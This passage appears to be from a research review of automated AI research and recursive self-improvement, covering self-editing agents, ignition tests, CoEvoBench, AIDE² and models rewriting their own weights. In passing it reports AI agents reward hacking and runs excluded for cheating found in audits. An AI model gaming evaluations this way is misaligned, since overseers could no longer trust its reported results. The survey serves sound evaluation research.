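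- **SOL-ExecBench.** This benchmark measures how close 235 GPU kernels come to the estimated limits of the hardware. The average score rose from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the limit, so Recursive closed 18% of the remaining gap.

The gains were much smaller in the speedrun, where people had been competing for two years, than on the *autoresearch* task, which was three months old. We would expect this if easy improvements are found first. The comparison is indirect, though, because the tasks differ and a 2.8% saving on heavily optimised code may be harder to find than a 30% speedup elsewhere.

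Recursive also started its system from a much simpler program on the *autoresearch* task. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the earlier record. The simpler program left far more room for improvement, but the final error was still clearly worse than the 0.9109 the system reached when it started from Karpathy's code. Recursive notes that the underlying models may already have known many of the public techniques, so even this result doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them independently.

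These benchmark scores don't measure whether Recursive's system became faster or better at research. Better kernels could eventually help, since language models run on GPUs, but the small models from the other two tasks couldn't replace the models that run the search. The headline results also compare finished solutions with earlier records, so they don't show whether later experiments produced smaller gains. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk with the same title as the post, Recursive's Richard Socher (2026) similarly distinguishes self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on nanochat.

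### Where the agents' new ideas came from

The company Prime Intellect tested two coding agents over several sessions on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the training method and its settings. The goal was to reach a fixed accuracy in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 GPU hours over two weeks.

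Claude Code improved by 60 steps in each of its two continuations, after subtracting the progress people made. It reached 3,100 steps in its first session, 3,040 in the next and 2,930 in the last, so the total gain grew from 60 steps to 110. But people had brought the record down to 2,990 before the last session, and the agent built on their methods, so 50 of those 110 steps were their progress. About 20 of the agent's own 60 steps in the last session came from removing harmful parts of the method.

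Prime Intellect also ran a session that required every idea to be new. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none beat the baseline. The company concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving. The agents were also bad at noticing those records. Claude Code had stopped working, and it found one of its most useful methods, a variant of Muon, only because someone had to restart it.

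## Whether self-modifying agents become better at improving themselves

Some agents edit the code they run on, so a change that makes an agent better at its tasks might also make it better at making the next edit. There is some evidence that a later version of such an agent can be better at making improvements than an earlier one, but very little that this advantage grows from one generation to the next.

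A rising score can't show that the improver got better, because the agent it works on changes at the same time. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with two starting points, A and B. Any improver would raise the score by 0.1 from A and by 0.8 from B. If an early improver starts from A and a later one from B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally skilled.

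An ignition test avoids this problem by giving both improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then comparing the agents they produce.

### STOP, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2024), is a simple version of self-modification. Its improver is a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, and uses a language model to write better versions. The improver then applies the same process to its own code. The language model's weights stay fixed.

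According to *Dalek* (2026), which describes a different agent design, STOP's average performance rose from one iteration to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. STOP included an ignition test, which gave successive improvers the same held-out tasks and initial solutions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the outcome as mixed, because the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A model apparently has to be fairly capable before its edits to its own improver do more good than harm.

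The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA, 2025) extended self-editing from a small improver program to a coding agent's whole codebase. It kept the changes that improved the agent's performance on its tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also edits a whole coding agent, but its archive lets it return to earlier versions. In published results collected by Li and colleagues, its score rose over 80 rounds from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with hidden tests, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. The agents added tools for reading selected lines of a file and replacing exact pieces of text. They also began to retry after an empty patch and to write several patches before choosing one.

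Some of these changes were useful beyond the tasks used to select them. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The best agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

To test whether self-editing mattered, the developers ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. This version reached 39% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points. Letting improved agents make the edits added another 11 points, for a total gain of 30. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, scores rose from 14% to 28% when the original agent made the edits and to 38% with the full system.

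This is evidence that the agents became better improvers, but it isn't an ignition test. The full system and the version with a fixed improver worked on different agents after the first few rounds, so some of the 11-point difference may have come from better starting points. The share of new agents that could still edit code measures the improver's skill more directly. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed improver. But it was also 32.5% in a version that allowed self-editing without an archive, and that version reached only 23% on SWE-bench. Self-editing seems to have helped only when the system could go back to earlier agents after a bad change.

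People still designed much of the process in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The archive procedure stayed fixed, and a hand-written routine turned each agent's test results into instructions for the next edit.

### Why a good agent can be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that does well on coding tasks will also be good at editing its own code. Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. A high-scoring agent's code might be harder to extend and improve than a lower-scoring agent's.

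The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity, after the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is closer to what compounding requires because it favors agents that produce good agents. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, improves agents that work on coding tasks, and people chose the measure.

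A later system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that it used for selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that its final harness also improved on two benchmarks that the system had not used, gaining 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. In the same study, the harness that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. This shows that descendants can look good on the selection tasks and do worse elsewhere, but it doesn't settle which system is better, because the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

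### Letting agents rewrite the rewriting procedure

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made one of the fixed parts editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents stayed fixed.

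On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds. The two systems' results differed in other fields, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent good at editing code. The tasks there included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests from five runs of 100 rounds each.

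| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent with its original meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full hyperagents beat those with a fixed meta agent by a statistically significant margin. They also did slightly better than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but that difference could be due to chance. The main benefit was therefore that the system adapted its own editing procedure to a new field, which a person had to do for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

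Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and had them grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They transferred the task agent, the meta agent or both, to separate the effects of the two. They kept the meta agent fixed during this test, so any difference came from what it had already learned.

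| Part moved from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.0–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The evolved meta agents were much better at making improvements than the original. They had written themselves a tool for tracking scores over time and a memory for storing conclusions. In one memory entry, an agent recorded that a recent version was accepting 94% of the papers it reviewed, attributed this to an earlier overcorrection, and planned stricter rules for rejection. Tracking scores and storing conclusions could help with almost any task.

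Chen, Zhu and Zheng, whose audit covers papers up to 17 October 2026, didn't count the transfer experiment as a proper ignition test because it transferred both parts of the agent together. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents* includes the result for the meta agent alone, which answers that objection.

A bigger problem is that the initial task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a meta agent could gain a lot just by getting it to work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the evolved meta agents were better at fixing a broken agent, but weaker evidence that they were better at improving a working one. In a separate run, an evolved meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had built for this benchmark, and raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%. It would take a matching run with the original meta agent to tell whether the evolved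 one was better at improving the grader.

The advantage also shrank in longer runs. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The hyperagents from the earlier runs finished only 0.01 higher than they had after 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent. ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the same test, so a higher score was possible.

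This pattern looks more like a head start than compounding, although the confidence intervals are wide. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results suggest improvements can build up across runs but do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### What AIDE² changed in its own agent

Weco AI's AIDE² selects its agents on AI research tasks, which test the skill that matters most for compounding self-improvement. Most earlier systems used coding benchmarks as a stand-in. AIDE²'s tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for hard optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses.

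Srikanth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout for the outer loop, which rewrites the research agent, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash for the agent itself. They chose the stronger model for rewriting because proposing a new agent costs much less than testing it.

Grading the agents on private data changed which rewrites were rejected. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent so far on the public score, which agents can see while they work, but not on the private score.

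The main run lasted eight days, and its seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85 of 99. They raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of the agent that Weco's engineers had built. The two further runs had fewer accepted rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself, because grades are noisy and a loop that keeps the highest-graded version will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how often this would happen if every proposal were as good as the original and the errors were independent. Out of 99 proposals, the loop would accept 4.2 on average, and it would accept seven or more in about one run in nine.

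The timing is harder to explain by luck. Lucky acceptances come mostly at the start, because each one makes the record harder to beat. On average, 2.9 of the 4.2 lucky acceptances would fall within the first 25 proposals. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in that period and five afterwards.

The initial agent always refines its highest-scoring solution and includes the full history of its attempts in its prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favours those that have worked well but keeps trying the others. Every five steps, it continues from the best solution so far with a different strategy, which helps when one approach stops producing gains.

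The final agent also replaced the full history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the initial agent's, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can make more attempts on a fixed budget.

One rule in the new code was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed which solution the agent picked. Another change fixed a scoring script that failed a whole task when a single test case crashed, so part of the rise in the grade may have come from the repaired script rather than from better research.

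### How the improved agents did on new tasks

Tests on other benchmarks are better evidence, because their scores played no part in selecting the agents. Srikanth and colleagues used four:

- **ALE-Bench** has optimisation problems from programming contests.
- **MLE-Bench** has machine-learning competitions.
- **FML-Bench** has machine-learning research projects with existing code.
- **WeatherBench 2** provided a task unlike any in the selection set, improving the core of a physics-based weather model.

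| Benchmark | Initial agent | Step-47 agent | Step-85 agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, improvement in % | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both evolved agents beat the initial one on every benchmark, so the run produced real and fairly general improvements. The advantage over the human-built agent was less clear. The final agent matched it on FML-Bench and led on MLE-Bench by about the size of the measurement error. The clearest win was on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than the simple initial agent.

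On the weather task, both evolved agents found nearly the same improvement in all three attempts. The initial and human-built agents found a comparable improvement in at most one attempt, so their averages depend heavily on luck. The evolved agents were more reliable here, but this was a single task.

The step-47 agent did better than the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. Both differences are within measurement error, so they aren't evidence that the agent got worse, but they suggest that most of the useful change had happened by step 47. The last two accepted rewrites brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench. This is consistent with shrinking gains from the loop. However, the human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout, so these results don't show what a better improver would have achieved.

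The improvements also helped other language models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final agent's harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the initial one. This was partly because the initial agent's prompts were sometimes too long for a model to read, which ended 48 of its runs early. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance. The final agent also did less reward hacking on a separate set of tasks, although nobody had selected for that.

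### The AIDE² ignition test

For the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had produced it. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same research agent, a copy of the step-47 agent. The final grade averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one.

With three runs each, the test could detect only a large difference. If the final grades of individual runs typically fall about 0.01 above or below their average, the gap between the two averages would have to exceed about 0.02 to rule out chance, which is more than a quarter of the rise in the main run. A smaller advantage could still matter a lot if it recurred in every generation. But the test already required about 300 new rewrites, three times as many as the main run, and Srikanth and colleagues considered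 further runs too expensive.

There may also have been little room for improvement. The main run continued from the same step-47 agent, with the human-built agent as the improver, and finished at 0.778. That score and all these averages are within 0.004 of one another. If the tasks, the budget and Gemini 3 Flash made it hard to get much beyond 0.78, a good improver and a very good one would reach similar scores.

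The evolved agent may have improved faster, since its average reached the final range after roughly 20 steps, compared with roughly 40 for the human-built agent. If this difference is real, it would matter more than the equal final results, because needing half as many steps for the same improvement is close to Sunehag's definition of positive recursive gain. Someone could then stop after 20 steps, move to harder tasks and start again.

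However, an average of three runs can rise early because one run found a good rewrite by chance, and how quickly runs reach a given level varies a lot. Srikanth and colleagues call the early rise a possible gain and say it doesn't establish that the evolved agent needs fewer steps. The agents were also graded on the selection tasks, so nobody knows whether those produced in the two halves of the test differ on new tasks.

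Some of what the evolved agent had learned could not help it much in this test. Short prompts are useful when money is the limit, but here each run was limited to a fixed number of steps, and most of the outer loop's cost comes from testing rewrites. The way the agent divides its effort among strategies could still help.

The human-built agent is also a high standard, because it took two years to engineer. The evolved lineage started from a deliberately simple agent, and after five accepted rewrites it had produced one that ran the outer loop about as well. That agent may be a much better improver than the initial one. Testing this would require a third set of runs with the initial agent in the outer loop. If the initial agent did much worse, the lineage would have become better at making improvements, even without surpassing the human-built agent.

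The result is therefore consistent with either no gain or a substantial gain in the ability to improve agents. Even a clear win would have shown progress across only one change of improver. To show compounding, the winner would have to run the loop and produce a still better improver, which would have to beat its predecessor by a margin that holds or grows as the work gets harder.

### Ignition tests of other systems

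Few researchers have tested whether a later improver outperforms an earlier one under the same conditions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of them claim to have produced a better improver. Only four of the 26 compare the two improvers from the same starting point and with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of these, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results. Another three studies used the same starting point but didn't say whether the budgets were equal, and the later improver did better in all three.

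Six of the seven results are favourable, but all seven come from studies that claim success, so the count is a poor guide to how often such systems succeed. The count excludes AIDE² because Srikanth and colleagues don't claim a better improver.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* reports the most informative of the three favourable tests with equal budgets. Its system can change its training data, its harness and its model's weights, and it revises its rules for choosing which of these to change next. In the test, the original improver worked on one copy of a system and the updated improver worked on an identical copy. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, about 47% more.

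Compounding requires this kind of advantage, and unlike the hyperagents, the two improvers were not repairing an agent that scored zero. The 2.3-point difference is weaker evidence the more the result varies from run to run. The test also covers only one update, so it can't show whether the next one would bring a similar advantage.

MASS, another of the three, shows how the choice of evaluator can affect such a result. It uses one model as the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser. Scores from model judges rose, but scores on two benchmarks that check answers by running code stayed flat. In the third, Sivia, the procedure the system learned for updating a skill did better than its initial one.

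Two studies come closest to testing compounding because they compare more than two generations, though their budgets were not clearly equal. RSIFlow gave the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 the same initial task agent. Ishibashi and colleagues applied the programs from three successive rounds to the same initial model. In both studies, the later improvers did better. With equal budgets and repeated runs, this design could show whether each new generation's advantage was growing or shrinking.

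Repeated runs are also rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 73% of the 90 studies reported only one run of the loop or didn't give the number of runs. By that standard, the three complete AIDE² runs are unusually good evidence, even though they differed in how many rewrites they accepted.

Another objection is that self-editing may not be the best use of computation. *Dalek* cites a study by Wang and colleagues that gave agents equal feedback and computing budgets while they worked. Automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat letting the original agent spend more computation on each task, and the changes carried over poorly to new tasks. The AIDE² results on other benchmarks partly answer this objection, because every agent there worked under the same limits and the evolved ones still did better than the initial one. But those results don't count the computation used to find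 the improvements, which an agent would have to recover through later use.

In one newer system, the updated agent went on to improve itself further. In *RSI-Env*, an agent scored 82.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, then changed its harness and reached 85.0%. The changed agent wrote 48 training examples, retrained its model on them and reached 88.0%. The two equal gains don't establish a steady pace of improvement, because one came from the harness and the other from the weights. Without a run in which the original agent did the retraining, we can't tell whether the harness change helped with the retraining.

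The same experiments also cast doubt on whether a more capable agent is automatically better at improving agents. *RSI-Env* had outside agents make the improvements, and stronger ones did not consistently get better results. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* had reported something similar among an agent's own descendants. If skill at tasks does not reliably bring skill at improving agents, a loop that selects only for task scores could keep producing agents that are better at tasks but no better at making improvements.

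## Whether gains continue over repeated rounds

When frontier models improve another AI system over repeated rounds, most of the gain usually comes at the start, and later gains are smaller and rarer. This is evidence against compounding if the models have stopped learning from their results, but much weaker evidence if the test has a maximum score or the experiment ended too soon.

### What five models achieved in 24 hours

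In *CoEvoBench* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues asked five frontier models to turn a weak AI agent into a good one. The agent combined a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with a minimal harness. Each frontier model could retrain the small model, rewrite the harness or do both. Each had 24 hours, four GPUs and $100 to spend on training examples from a larger model.

The agent had to do five kinds of work: repairing software, using a command line, operating everyday apps, handling telecoms customer service, and using tools with a memory of earlier conversations. Each frontier model made three attempts at each kind, for 75 runs in total. The agent could study some tasks in detail, but saw only scores on a second set, which it used to compare candidates. A third, held-out set decided the final result.

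Xiao and colleagues also tested a reference system, with a better harness and a version of the same small model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

| System | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1.1% | – |
| Improved by Kimi K3 | 7.9% | 19% |
| Improved by Qwen3.8-max | 9.4% | 23% |
| Improved by GLM-5.3 | 12.2% | 31% |
| Improved by Claude Opus 5 | 24.2% | 64% |
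| Improved by GPT-6 Astra | 31.2% | 83% |
| Reference system | 37.4% | 100% |

These are weighted averages that exclude the effect of retraining in runs where an audit found cheating. Astra's agents scored 37.9% at operating apps, compared with 33.3% for the reference system, but only 24.4% on command-line tasks, where the reference system scored 46.5%. With an even smaller target model, Astra closed 64% of the gap.

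### How quickly the gains shrank

Xiao and colleagues reviewed 28 runs that improved on the starting agent. The first candidate typically supplied about three quarters of the total gain, and it was the largest single step in 25 of those runs. If gains shrink by a constant ratio *r*, a first step of that size implies an *r* of about 0.25, far below the 1 needed for steady progress.

That figure exaggerates the slowdown, because the steps didn't have equal budgets. A model might spend hours on its first candidate and then make small adjustments. The starting agent was also easy to improve. On software repair, for example, the small model couldn't follow the required format for its actions, so a better harness could let it use abilities it already had.

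In runs with at least five candidates, Xiao and colleagues set aside the first candidate and split the rest into an earlier and a later half. The share of candidates that set a new best fell by more than half from the earlier group to the later one.

As with AIDE²'s accepted rewrites, chance alone would produce some of this decline. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of candidates within each run. Candidates in the earlier half set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, but those in the later half did not. If the models had kept learning from feedback, the later candidates should also have beaten chance.

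In the longest run, Astra produced 16 candidates for the app tasks. After quick early gains, only two candidates improved on the previous best. In both cases, Astra had first revised the harness and then retrained the small model to suit it.

### Why a better harness can undo earlier training

Another of Astra's runs on the app tasks shows why the order matters. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 51.

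| Small model's weights | Earlier harness | Later harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 38 |
| After the first training | 35 | 34 |
| After retraining for the later harness | – | 42 |

After the first training, the model solved five more tasks than the original when using the harness it was trained for. Astra then added tools for finding files, filtering contacts and opening attachments. These helped the original model so much that the trained model solved four fewer tasks than it did. After retraining, the model solved four more tasks than the original, but the retraining used about twice as many examples as the first training.

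The training examples were records of successful attempts with one harness, so the model learned habits that suited that harness. For example, it might learn to search folders one by one, which wastes steps once a new tool can find the file directly.

Xiao and colleagues found the same effect when they moved 35 retrained models to the reference harness. The models' average score fell from 19.8% to 2.6%, while the score of the developer's instruction-tuned model rose from 30.2% to 37.8%. The reference harness was therefore generally better but didn't suit the retrained models.

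A loop that improves both parts may therefore have to retrain repeatedly just to keep its earlier gains, which adds computation to each round. Broader training may avoid some of this retraining, since the instruction-tuned model worked fairly well with both harnesses.

On average, the new harnesses added 15.7 points, while retraining added 4.9. Astra tried retraining in all six of its runs on software repair and command-line tasks. Every retrained version did worse than the original, so Astra submitted the original weights each time.

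### Progress from one model release to the next

Gains can shrink within a run even as newer models become better at the same job. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The study used four small models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

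The untrained models averaged 7.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised this to 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%, the best score when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. The gain over the untrained models grew from 2.4 points to 15.7 in about half a year, though part of that growth reflects the switch from the cheaper Sonnet line to Opus.

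This resembles an ignition test because the budgets and starting points are equal. But Anthropic's researchers built the newer models with more resources as well as more help from AI, so the trend can't show how much of the improvement came from earlier Claude models.

The agents were also far behind human teams. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the small models averaged 51.1%, though with far more compute. The untrained models scored 18.1% when shown a few worked examples, which suggests that part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models the expected answer format. However, agents beat the developers on some narrow targets. One agent trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

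Several later systems improved results on the benchmark by giving the agent's work more structure, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

### Whether agents learn from their own attempts

In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du et al., 2026), agents chose the training data and a few settings for a fixed model. Each attempt started from the same untrained model, so only the agent's understanding of the problem could carry over. Four agents each worked on six benchmarks, and in 14 of the 24 runs a later attempt beat the first.

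The first attempt was the best in 10 of 24 runs, or about 42%. The median run had 4.5 attempts, and in a run of four equally promising attempts, the first would have a 25% chance of being the best. Feedback therefore doesn't seem to have made later attempts better on average.

Meng and colleagues also emphasise that, of 23 runs in which agents continued past their best attempt, 18 ended with a lower score than that attempt and five matched it. None could have ended higher, because a higher-scoring attempt would itself have been the best. These results show that agents often kept going without benefit, which wastes money, but they aren't independent evidence that agents can't improve.

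Some agents made real discoveries in later attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 15% on a mathematics competition for eight attempts, then scored 55%.

A separate trial came closer to self-improvement by having Kimi K2.6 choose training data for a copy of itself. Over seven attempts, the copy's scores on software tasks rose from 8% to 22%, but the model scored 33% before any of this training. The best attempt used a single example and almost no training, which should have changed the model very little, so something other than bad training data probably caused much of the drop from 33%.

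### Whether agents change how models learn

A better learning algorithm could help every later training run, so it is a more promising source of compounding than a dataset made for one benchmark. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find one. An agent had four hours to rewrite the training code in a research project. The code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator the agent couldn't use scored the result.

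Six AI systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, attempted ten projects. On the scoring scale, each project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two fifths of the attempts did worse than the original code. The averages are low partly because a score of 1 requires results such as predicting every word of a text with certainty.

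Of 263 submissions whose changes could be classified, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as its length, batch size or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, by altering its objective, feedback, data or the rule for updating its weights. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes alone don't explain the whole difference.

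The best of these changes were substantial. The project used trial-and-error learning on a task that required a model to act over several steps. Some agents first computed the best move in each position and trained the model to imitate it, which raised the success rate from 17% to 100%.

More reasoning effort made agents more likely to change how the model learned, from 8% of submissions at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest. Agents can therefore alter core learning algorithms, sometimes well, but each agent had only one scored submission per project, so the benchmark doesn't test whether finding one better algorithm helps an agent find the next.

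### Models that edit their own weights

In the main contrary case, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its marked answers to mathematics practice problems. In a method they call self-rewriting, the model wrote code that changed the weights directly, without the usual training process, and tested each changed version against the original.

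Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits; otherwise, it withdrew its edits or found none worth keeping. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% for the original model to 57.8% after the first submitted edit, 61.3% after the second and 63.8% after the third.

However, every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the eight sessions were separate attempts at a first improvement. Three unrelated results have a one in six chance of being in ascending order, so the rising scores are no evidence of compounding.

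The best edit increased one setting by the same amount in 48 of the model's layers. The share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose. The edit seems mainly to have helped the model finish answers it would otherwise have got stuck on.

Smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and most of its code didn't run. The 4-billion-parameter model broke itself by adding random noise to its weights and eventually withdrew its changes. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each model had only one session on its own weights, but the results resemble those in STOP, where self-improvement helped only the most capable model.

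In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), Zhang and Li had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights over five generations. In each generation, the model wrote eight possible edits, and the best one became permanent if it raised the model's score on a fixed set of 500 problems. The edited model then wrote the next set of edits.

The gains over the five generations were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. With four answers to each problem, a gain of 0.10 points is two more correct answers out of 2,000, so the exact sequence means little. Accuracy on a held-out test rose 1.45 points overall, from 76.30% to 77.75%, compared with 2.50 points on the problems used for selection. The experiment shows that the gains from a few such edits can add up, but there was no sign of the gains getting larger. Zhang and Li didn't run an ignition test, so it isn't clear whether editing made the model better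 at improving itself.

### What a plateau proves

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a short proof that gains on a capped score must approach zero if the rounds continue forever. If the cap is 100, a system that starts at 40 can gain at most 60 points in total, so at most 60 rounds can add a full point or more, and at most 600 can add a tenth of a point or more.

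The same limit applies to a system whose research ability doubles every round. Gains measured in points also understate progress near the top of a scale. A score that rises from 80 to 90 to 95 out of 100 gains half as many points the second time, although each round halves the remaining errors.

A maximum score of 100 forces gains to shrink only eventually. A system that starts at 40 could gain 4, 8, 16 and then 32 points to reach 100. Gains that shrink while the score is still around 30 need another explanation, such as tasks the system can't do, too little time or a failure to learn from feedback.

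Levelling off is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined 401 software development sessions in which the amount of changed code fell steadily from one saved version to the next. Programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools.

A ceiling on test scores explains little of the *CoEvoBench* result. When Xiao and colleagues kept the new harnesses but swapped in the developer's instruction-tuned model, the average score rose from 21.8% to 33.9%, so much higher scores were possible with a model of the same size. The clearest exception is telecoms customer service with the smaller target model, where Astra's agents averaged 96% and had little room to improve.

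The short compute budget is a more serious possibility. Four GPUs for 24 hours provide 96 GPU-hours, whereas developers typically use thousands of GPU-hours for instruction tuning, so some of those higher scores may have been unattainable with so little compute. In a short run, a pause can also look like a plateau. AIDE² accepted no rewrites between steps 6 and 28, then accepted five more, and Sonnet 5 needed nine attempts for its jump in mathematics. Xiao and colleagues didn't test longer runs.

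Even so, a lack of time can't explain why models with the same budget got such different results, or why some used it badly. When retraining failed to help on command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-max attributed this to a shortage of data, generated more and trained again. Astra abandoned retraining after one poor result. Qwen also often chose its final version by its score on tasks it had trained on, which can reward memorisation. Astra submitted retrained weights in seven of its 15 runs, and in valid runs they added 13 points on average. Kimi K3 submitted retrained weights in 14 of 15, for an average gain of 2.9 points.

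Spare resources didn't solve the problem in *RSIBench-Data* either. Most agents stopped long before they ran out of time or money, and the median run used less than seven of its 16 hours and about an eighth of its $500 training budget.

The *CoEvoBench* evidence therefore favours a failure to learn from feedback, most clearly in the weaker models. Astra did change course when its results were poor, so the short budget remains a plausible explanation in its case. A run of several days could show which explanation is right, especially if the tasks got harder as scores rose. The improver also stayed the same throughout these runs, because Astra was working on a much smaller model that couldn't replace it. The plateau is evidence of how far today's models can take such a loop, and a better improver might get further.

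## Whether AI-scientist pipelines can choose questions and judge results

In nearly every loop described so far, people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. If people must keep doing this, Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research. Anthropic thinks models may acquire this kind of judgement, which would remove that limit. Sceptics doubt it because nobody has a score for whether a question was worth asking, so models can't practise choosing questions the way they can practise making a program run faster.

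In 2026, agents matched or beat expert researchers on several problems that came with a score. They did much worse when they had to decide what counted as a good answer.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

An AI-scientist pipeline carries out a whole research project. The best known is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. A language model proposes ideas, checks them against published work, and writes and runs code for the experiments. It then writes up the results as a conference-style paper, which a model reviews much as a referee would. The first version worked from human-written code templates. The second, from 2025, needed no templates and explored a tree of possible experiments.

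Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version of its AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it under an earlier agreement (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference and usually accept papers that the conference itself would not. The developers' 2026 journal article about the AI Scientist describes the pipeline, so it isn't evidence that the pipeline can write papers of journal standard.

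Another company, Intology, did get a paper from its system Zochi into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

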